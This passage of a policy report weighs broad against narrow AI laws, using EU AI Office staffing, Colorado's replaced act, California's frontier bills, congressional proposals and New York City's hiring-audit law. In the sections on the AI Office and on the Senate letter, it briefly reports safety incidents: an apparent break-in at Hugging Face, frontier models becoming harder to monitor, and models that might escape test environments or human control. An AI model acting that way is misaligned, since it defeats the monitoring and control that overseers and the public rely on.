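### Whether national authorities shield the frontier staff

The Act makes national authorities responsible for overseeing most high-risk systems, which should keep that work away from the AI Office. It is too early to tell how well this will work, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

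There are already reasons to doubt that the separation will be complete. When the AI Office began enforcing the Act, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warned that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating national authorities and giving them enough resources. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission had acknowledged that member states have trouble securing specialised staff, and argued that moving some systems to the AI Office would relieve the national authorities. The shortage of national staff has therefore already been a reason to give the AI Office more work.

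National authorities may also compete with the AI Office for staff. If 27 governments each need a few people who can examine a machine-learning system, they will recruit from the same small pool of European experts. This dilution would not be visible in the AI Office's workload. The competition is only an inference, though, because no published figures show how many such experts the national authorities have hired or where they came from.

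### What the 2026 amendment did to the office

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is the closest thing to an experiment on the staffing argument, because legislators widened one regulator's remit and the Commission had to estimate the cost in advance.

The office's new remit includes model developers' own products and the AI inside the largest platforms. The Commission said officials would examine documentation, training data and sometimes source code, and deal with serious incidents and complaints. They would also check systems that providers had classed as not high-risk, and assess some products before they go on sale.

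The Commission wrote that the office's current staff were sufficient only for its current scope, and that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts. MLex reported these as 53 additional staff, but the Commission's own financial statement is less generous. Only 38 were new. The office would find the other 15 among its existing staff:

| Existing staff to move | Number |
|---|---|
| Contract staff with legal and procedural expertise | 5 |
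| Officials | 5 |
| Contract staff to set up a "sandbox", where firms test AI under supervision | 3 |
| IT and administrative staff | 2 |

The wider scope therefore adds staff but also spreads them across more tasks. The 15 people are about a tenth of the office. If they all came from the safety unit, it would lose about 40% of its people, but ten of them have profiles that do not involve testing models. The Commission did not give the specialities of the other five, who are officials. If all five came from the safety unit, it would complete four fewer full reviews a year in the worked example. That loss would matter, but it would be much smaller than if inspectors had to spend two hours on each of 10,000 harmless tools.

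The money for the new posts comes mostly from the EU's existing digital budget. The Commission planned to pay the contract staff from the Digital Europe Programme, using its artificial intelligence budget line in 2027. This suggests the cost falls on AI projects more than on frontier oversight. The Commission budgeted about €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract and seconded posts. That is roughly €101,000 each, which is too little to attract many people from a frontier developer.

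The delay is the more serious problem. The Commission wanted the extra staff in place before the new provisions applied, and it budgeted for them from the middle of 2026. The amendment took effect on schedule, but the 38 new posts still depended on the 2027 budget. This fits Mendeloff's warning that legislatures find it easier to pass a statute than to fund it every year.

The gap between the office's responsibilities and its staff probably does little harm for now. The rules on high-risk systems are not yet in force, and in November 2026 the procedure for the office's enforcement against AI systems was still a draft, on which the Future of Life Institute commented in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The office's general complaint tool has already created some work. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering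 Google and Meta systems* explains that complainants must identify themselves so that staff can judge whether they are entitled to complain. The office does not have to investigate every complaint, however, so it has more control over its workload than Austria's data protection authority had.

The estimate of 53 posts may also be too high for the law that passed. During the negotiations, a compromise text from the Council's presidency placed more restrictions on the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in its summary *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the final version leaves some systems with national authorities, including those used by border control and financial institutions.

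Much of the new work is also closely related to frontier models. A company's chatbot is often its most capable model with an interface and some safeguards, and the Commission argued that evaluating the model would help officials understand the product, and vice versa. The Commission has an interest in making this argument because it is asking for more power, but the argument is reasonable for a product such as ChatGPT. It is weaker for the AI features in a large online shop, which may have nothing to do with a frontier model. Christoph thought the additional responsibilities would "compound the resourcing challenge", which is probably right until the new staff arrive.

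### What the office did first

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

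In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

This is what a regulator with a broad law and sensible priorities would do. Borak (2026) had predicted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably begin with safety and security. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI had urged it to concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. So far there is no sign that labelling chatbots has made frontier models a lower priority, but the high-risk rules, which will create much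 more competition for the office's attention, do not apply yet.

However, sending questions is the easiest thing the office can do. Next, it could evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and after that it can order changes or take the model off the market. Pour Demain and two other organisations, The Future Society and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 asking for the full range of these measures. They complained that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about things like computing power and test results. Forty people can read forty companies' answers, but checking even a few of them would be slow.

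The lack of fines after four months is weak evidence about enforcement capacity. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against the largest platforms in August 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, as Christoph recounts, even though its platform team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases.

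### What a broad bill made possible

The AI Office is a good historical example for defenders of a broad definition. According to an article in the European Business Review, legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models to a bill about AI in general and agreed in December 2023 to centralise expertise in a strong office. The officials who now send questions to OpenAI have their powers because a broad bill was already moving through the legislative process.

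The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law. If the Commission had started a separate frontier bill in early 2023, at that speed it would have become law in the first half of 2026, and enforcement would have begun later. By that estimate, the broad bill saved more than a year.

But the EU can move faster. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025, a deal followed in May, and Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The amendment was in force eight months after the proposal, though postponing duties that businesses dislike is easier than creating new ones. California passed a frontier act in 2025 without having a broad AI law. The broad bill was therefore not the only way to get frontier oversight, even if it was perhaps the quickest way for Europe.

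The example also supports the argument that broad laws build capacity, but in a narrower form than its defenders usually claim. The broad law provided the safety unit's legal powers and organisation, while its technical skill came from people who had already worked on advanced AI, rather than from work on ordinary AI products. The staff Transformer named came from outside, including the University of Oxford, Google and the British institute.

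Legal experience seems to carry over better. The Commission cited its enforcement against online platforms as a source of lessons for the AI Act, including clear procedures and close cooperation with national authorities. But that experience came from a law whose heaviest duties fall on a small number of very large companies, not from a broad definition of AI.

The Act created one body that helps with the staff shortage. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts on two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They advise on classifying and evaluating general-purpose models, and the AI Office can appoint some of them to carry out evaluations. But they are not employees and also advise national authorities, so the office cannot count them as 60 more staff.

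### The longer record of data protection

The AI Act is too new to show how a broad law affects its enforcers over many years. The GDPR, another very broad law, has applied since 2018 and has drained and built enforcement capacity at the same time.

The record on resources supports the critics, since most data protection authorities are short of staff. Christoph adds that dividing enforcement among national authorities slowed it, and that critics have accused some of them of applying the law inconsistently. The AI Act avoids this division for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces those rules itself.

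The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the ICO, is better funded. Its fee income of £98.0 million is roughly as much as the AI Security Institute started with. Spreading a fee over a million organisations is a convenient way to fund a regulator. A frontier law cannot do that, but it could raise the same sum from a few rich companies. Ten developers would each have to pay £9.8 million, or about $13 million. That is less than 3% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the three state acts, and a far smaller share for the biggest ones.

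The GDPR's record on AI models gives more support to defenders of broad laws. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before any AI law applied to it, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's authority intervened, though it went ahead the following year.

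These authorities acted quickly against some of the richest companies in the world, using a law that was not written with chatbots in mind. A narrow law written in 2016 for the most worrying AI of the day would almost certainly not have covered ChatGPT.

Their powers concerned personal data, however. An official could ask whether OpenAI had a lawful reason to use someone's messages, but the GDPR does not cover whether a model can break out of a test environment or help an amateur make a pathogen. The Italian case also needed few specialists, because the authority could judge a privacy notice without testing the model. The GDPR therefore gave Europe early leverage over the companies that build frontier models but little ability to judge the dangers that frontier laws address.

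### The American states

States that chose narrow frontier laws offer little evidence for comparison yet. California's act took effect only in January 2026, New York's has yet to take effect, and the Illinois audits have yet to begin. There seem to be no public counts of the officials assigned to any of the three regimes, so it is unclear whether a state with a narrow law has assigned more people to frontier developers than the 40 or so in Brussels.

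New York and Illinois can charge large developers, so their funding is more secure than the AI Office's, but that doesn't guarantee they can hire the people they need. They aren't bound by the EU's citizenship rules when hiring, but like the AI Office, they have to compete with the salaries paid by the companies they oversee.

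## Whether broad laws use up political support for frontier rules

Anthropic made a political version of the dilution argument, saying that a broad law turns harmless firms into opponents and so reduces support for frontier rules. Enough AI laws have now passed, failed or been narrowed to test this. Supporters of the argument have to show that breadth caused the opposition to these laws and that frontier rules lost support as a result.

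### Colorado's first AI law never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

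Businesses objected to Colorado's SB24-205 before the governor signed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, arguing that the bill could harm useful AI tools and that nobody had first checked for gaps in existing law. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, and complained that it created a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI in the state. A week later, the lenders' trade association AFSA and other groups, speaking for thousands of companies, wrote in the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left most of their concerns unaddressed. Anthropic's argument predicts opponents like these, since few of them could have been building frontier models.

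Legislators then spent two years trying to fix the law. Reform stalled in two regular sessions and a special session, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), although the state moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Colorado*). In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up proposed a much lighter law.

On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the act, arguing among other things that its rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until legislators and rule-writers had finished their work, and on 27 April a magistrate judge put that pause into a court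 order. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order shielded companies from penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive".

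### What Colorado narrowed

The new law takes effect in January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology, which means software that processes personal data and computes outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations to help make decisions about individuals. Its main definition does not use the word AI.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Part the software must play in a decision | A substantial factor | More than a trivial factor |
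| Exemption for banks and credit unions | Yes | No |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Protection for firms accused of a violation | Certain defences in court | Usually 60 days to fix the problem, until 2030 |

Law firms disagree about whether the scope shrank. The legal blog Byte Back calls the new approach far narrower, because the software must process personal data and affect the outcome of a decision. It also notes that the law now excludes routine activities such as scheduling and customer service triage. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* finds that the law now covers some simpler software, banks and more healthcare organisations, and probably has a lower threshold for counting a decision as automated.

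Both firms agree that the duties are lighter. Suppose a credit union uses a basic scoring formula to turn down a car loan. The 2024 act had an exemption for credit unions. Under the 2026 act, the credit union must tell applicants that it uses such software, explain a refusal within 30 days, and let the applicant correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider. It need not study the formula's effects in advance, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Colorado has moved towards the approach Mendeloff recommended for toxic chemicals, with rules that cover more cases and require less in each one.

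### Whether breadth sank the Colorado act

In Colorado, the number of firms with burdensome duties mattered, since it was Polis's main complaint and the reason so many trade groups wrote letters. The definition of AI mattered much less. The 2024 act already exempted simple spreadsheets and spam filters, and opposition eased after legislators cut the duties, even though they also widened the scope in some respects.

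The lawsuit suggests another cause, pressure from the courts and from Washington, which probably decided the timing. The working group proposed a lighter law three weeks before xAI sued, so the idea did not come from the lawsuit. But two years of attempts had failed, and a replacement passed within five weeks of the suit. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, similarly describe the change as a response to complaints from both industry and the federal government.

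In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity, which it considered a violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. The federal complaint had little to do with breadth, because a law that covered only mortgage software would have drawn the same objection if it had contained the same rule.

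Frontier oversight did not visibly lose anything either. The 2024 act had no chapter on frontier models, so replacing it removed no frontier rules. Legislators were still passing AI bills, and three more, on chatbots, health care and psychotherapy, were awaiting Polis's signature when the replacement became law. They might have written a frontier bill if they hadn't spent two years repairing the act, but there is no sign that they had planned one. The act's collapse did not deter Illinois, which adopted its frontier act two months later.

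### Europe postponed the broad part of its law

The EU's 2026 amendment delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems by a year or more. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August 2026.

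Sources conflict about when the EU adopted the amendment. A European Parliament research note gives 29 May 2026, but the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which should settle the matter, records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, three days before it entered into force. The European Parliament reported 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

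The delay will exempt some systems beyond the new dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

The amendment also permanently reduced some duties. It limits "safety components", which can make a product's AI high-risk, to AI that its provider intends to protect people or property. Features that only improve convenience or performance no longer count. The amendment also moves machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it.

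Both supporters and critics of broad laws can cite this case. Critics can point out that all three EU institutions spent months on rules for ordinary software. A law that covered only frontier models would have had no recruitment rules to postpone, and the Commission could have used the time to build up the AI Office.

Defenders of broad laws can reply that the frontier rules were in the same statute and survived the fight almost unchanged. The regulation's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its reasons, mention no cut to the duties on models with systemic risk. One recital says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, although recitals are not binding and this one leaves staffing subject to the budget process. The high-risk rules may have protected the frontier chapter by giving legislators something else to concede.

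Supporters of separate laws can perhaps explain this most easily. Because the chapter on models has its own definition, its own duties and a single enforcer, it worked like a separate law, and legislators could rewrite the rest of the Act without changing it.

### The missing technical standards

A more mundane explanation is that the high-risk rules weren't ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has officially published, is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, the vendor of a hiring tool must decide for itself how much testing for bias is enough.

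According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these documents by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The regulation cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

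This explains the difference between the two parts of the Act even if legislators cared no more about the model rules than about the rest. The Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models and points developers to a code of practice instead. The model rules could also start on time without waiting for 27 governments to appoint inspectors, because the AI Office enforces them.

But missing standards cannot explain the permanent cuts, such as the new definition of a safety component, because a late standard only justifies moving a date. According to the recital on that change, the old definition risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. The recital on staff training mentions the burden on smaller companies. The law's breadth therefore seems to have caused some of the smaller changes, while the missing standards probably caused most of the delay.

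Legislators also wrote these explanations themselves, and a technical reason for a delay is easier to defend than a political one. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, noted that talk of reducing burdens and protecting competitiveness surrounded the amendment. Raposo (2026) concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had mostly given itself more time.

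The Act's breadth may also have delayed the standards. The standards bodies had to write requirements to suit both exam software and medical devices, which presumably takes longer than writing them for a few similar products. If so, the Act's scope contributed to the delay by requiring more preparation, even though frontier rules did not lose support.

### California rejected a narrow bill

Narrow AI bills can fail too, which suggests that breadth is not the main reason AI bills fail. California's SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and legislators passed it overwhelmingly, according to Michigan Public (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

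Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill partly because it was too narrow. He argued that regulating only the biggest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. By this reasoning, the bill covered both too little and too much. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) attributes the veto to excessive breadth in its headline and to insufficient breadth in its first sentence.

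In the same year, Polis criticised a bill for burdening everyone who uses AI, and Newsom criticised one for covering only the largest developers. Almost any scope is too narrow or too broad in some respect, so a governor who dislikes a bill for other reasons can usually object to its scope.

Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. The bill would have made companies legally liable for harms their models caused, required them to be able to shut the models down, imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training, and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. Technology companies fought it (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Newsom mentioned in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A narrow bill with strict duties can therefore meet serious opposition even when it does not regulate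 banks or recruiters, much as Shapiro and McGarity's account of employers and safety rules would suggest.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It still covered only very large models, so the objection about a false sense of security applied to it too. The duties had changed much more than the scope, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information. But Newsom may also have come to take the risks more seriously, so the change in duties may not fully explain his decision.

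| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | How demanding the duties are | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Many firms | Heavy | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Many firms | Light | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk rules | Many firms | Heavy | Postponed and trimmed |
| EU, rules on models with systemic risk | Few firms | Heavy | Enforceable since August 2026 |
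| California, SB 1047 | Few firms | Heavy | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Few firms | Light | In force |

In this small sample, light duties survived whether they fell on many firms or few, heavy duties on many firms did badly, and heavy duties on few firms had mixed results. This roughly fits Mendeloff's idea of a "regulatory budget", in which politicians tolerate only so much total burden. Six cases are too few to prove it, and several have other explanations, but they suggest that broad laws lose political support mainly when every covered firm has a lot to do. If so, a legislature can save a broad law by lightening the duties on ordinary firms, without changing its definition of AI.

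### Congress has kept to frontier developers

Members of Congress have mostly chosen a narrow scope. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that put its heaviest duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Taft, presents this narrow scope as a way to avoid the obstacles that stalled earlier technology bills, because most firms that only use AI would have no direct duties.

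Obernolte and Trahan then backed the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The narrow scope did not end the fight over state laws. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development. That would have threatened narrow frontier acts such as California's, but probably not Colorado's broader law, which regulates how companies use software. Londono (2026) insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any federal framework must override state rules, while many safety and consumer groups insisted that it must not.

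Supporters of frontier regulation also disagreed about how strict it should be. When Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could even make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. So a narrow bill can lose support because its rules look too weak.

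*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious frontier proposals were under consideration by 4 December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws. None had become law.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
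| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards | Discussion draft |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It was the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

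The proposals therefore became stricter between June and December while their scope stayed narrow. This gives some support to the idea that legislators will consider heavier duties when only a few firms have to bear them. But events may have caused most of the change. In September a group of organisations urged Senate leaders to pass binding standards for advanced AI, citing that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. Congress had still not passed any of the proposals, so there is little evidence that a narrow scope makes a law easy to pass.

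### One name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a term people had normally used for hypothetical systems far more capable than humans. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so the new name created no new legal duties for systems such as spam filters.

Work under the new name has stayed narrower than the name suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A very broad label can therefore come with demands on very few companies.

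The label could still make it harder to build support for frontier rules in particular. A voter who hears a senator promise to regulate super intelligence can't tell whether the senator means the few models that might escape human control or all the software that agencies now describe this way. Nobody seems to have measured whether this confusion has reduced support.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

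The political argument assumes that attention to AI is limited, so time spent on one kind of risk takes time from another. Critics of talk about human extinction have long claimed the reverse, that such talk distracts people from harms such as biased software. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

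Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, all on a single topic: catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much impact they would have.

Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it. Their rating of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. In the second, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop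 in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

These results make it less plausible that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. They are less useful for the dispute about broad laws, because Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, while critics of broad laws fear that rules on hiring tools will crowd out concern about frontier models. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered a survey straight afterwards, whereas a fight over a statute can last two years.

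The experiments also involved no legislators. A survey respondent can rate two risks highly without giving anything up, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on one bill has less time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

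In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, a law that also covers hiring and chatbots should be easier to rally support for than one that covers only catastrophic risk.

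The September letter to the Senate suggests that a frontier law can still attract wide support. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the letter's signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies alongside AI safety organisations. They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits for advanced AI, and mentioned chatbot rules for children only as one of several other measures that deserved attention. Some consumer groups will evidently campaign for frontier rules without getting a law on hiring tools in return, at least after a summer of alarming incidents.

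Frontier rules may be held up more by a shortage of floor time than by a lack of concern. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. In the same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) describes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. With so many bills waiting, a long debate over a broad law could delay a vote on frontier models even if most members wanted both. But no broad AI law has come close to a vote, so the frontier bills have so far mainly been waiting behind one another and the rest of Congress's business.

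## Whether narrow definitions let dangerous systems escape

A narrow law can save staff time and political support and still be worse than a broad one if dangerous systems fall outside it. In the worked example, the narrow law lost its advantage once about 37% of the dangerous systems were outside it. The share that would fall outside a real law is unknown.

An employer or software vendor can escape a law by claiming that its tool isn't AI, or that the tool matters too little to a decision for the law to apply. A frontier developer can't plausibly claim either about its chatbot, but its model can still escape if it was trained with less compute than the law's threshold, or if something goes wrong before the law's duties begin.

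### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some of the best evidence on relabelling, because the city has enforced it since July 2023 and largely leaves firms to decide whether it covers them. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit, audit results posted on its website, and notices to applicants.

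Legislators first meant to cover most hiring software, but the final law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The city then defined "substantially assist" narrowly, requiring the tool's output to be the only factor in the decision, the most important one, or one that can override the others, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

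Suppose two firms buy the same program, which scores job applicants out of 100. One firm weights the score at 40% and interviews and experience at 30% each, so the law applies. The other weights the score at 30% and interviews and experience at 35% each, so it has no duties to applicants under the law, even though a low score could easily keep someone from getting the job at either firm.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on job sites as an applicant might.

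| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers in *Null Compliance* had posted an audit, and the share is the same without the 124 that had no openings in the city. These low numbers don't prove evasion. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the audit on a page that is hard to find. But it may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or hidden an unflattering audit. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

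The replies to a follow-up email come closer to measuring how often firms exempt themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but the published totals don't distinguish firms that use no hiring software from firms that give it 30% of the weight in a decision. Two employers sent audits that the students had missed. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, which is a legal way to avoid the law's requirements.

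Some employers probably don't publish their audits for reasons unrelated to the law's definitions. The audits report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Some added that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 might help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. A wider definition would require more firms to publish, but they would have the same reason to withhold bad results.

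Officials have not done much better than the students at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

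According to AI Audits USA, a website about New York City's Local Law 144, city officials examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. Some companies may account for several of the 17, but the city's count was still a poor guide to how many employers were breaking the law. The city agreed to adopt most of the state comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

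So New York's experience only partly supports the case for broad definitions. A narrow trigger does let employers avoid the law, but much of the trouble comes from letting them decide for themselves whether it covers them, without telling anyone. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, yet *Null Compliance* reports that the city relies on complaints and has no power under the law to look for violations.

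Other laws already have partial remedies that don't require a wider definition of AI. Colorado's 2026 law covers software that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, so a firm could not escape it by giving a score 30% of the weight. The EU requires firms to register exempt systems, which at least gives inspectors a list of firms to question.

The New York evidence is also about how employers use software, so it doesn't show whether vendors rebuild AI tools as ordinary rule-based software to avoid a law, as AlgorithmWatch and its partners feared. Such rebuilding would be harder to detect, because vendors would have no duty to report it.

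### Capable models below the compute threshold

A frontier developer can end up below a compute threshold without hiding anything. In distillation, for example, a small model trained on a larger one's answers picks up much of its skill with a fraction of the computing power.

If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25, the small model appears to fall below California's threshold, however capable it is. The state counts later training of the same model but does not appear to count compute used to train a different one. New York dropped its coverage of distilled models like this one in March 2026, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

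How much distillation matters here depends on who does it. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the larger model, so it keeps most of its duties. A company that trains a small model on the answers of someone else's frontier model may have no duties, and it may also have fewer staff working on safety.

Better training methods have the same effect more slowly. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP at first would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is also below the EU's lower threshold.

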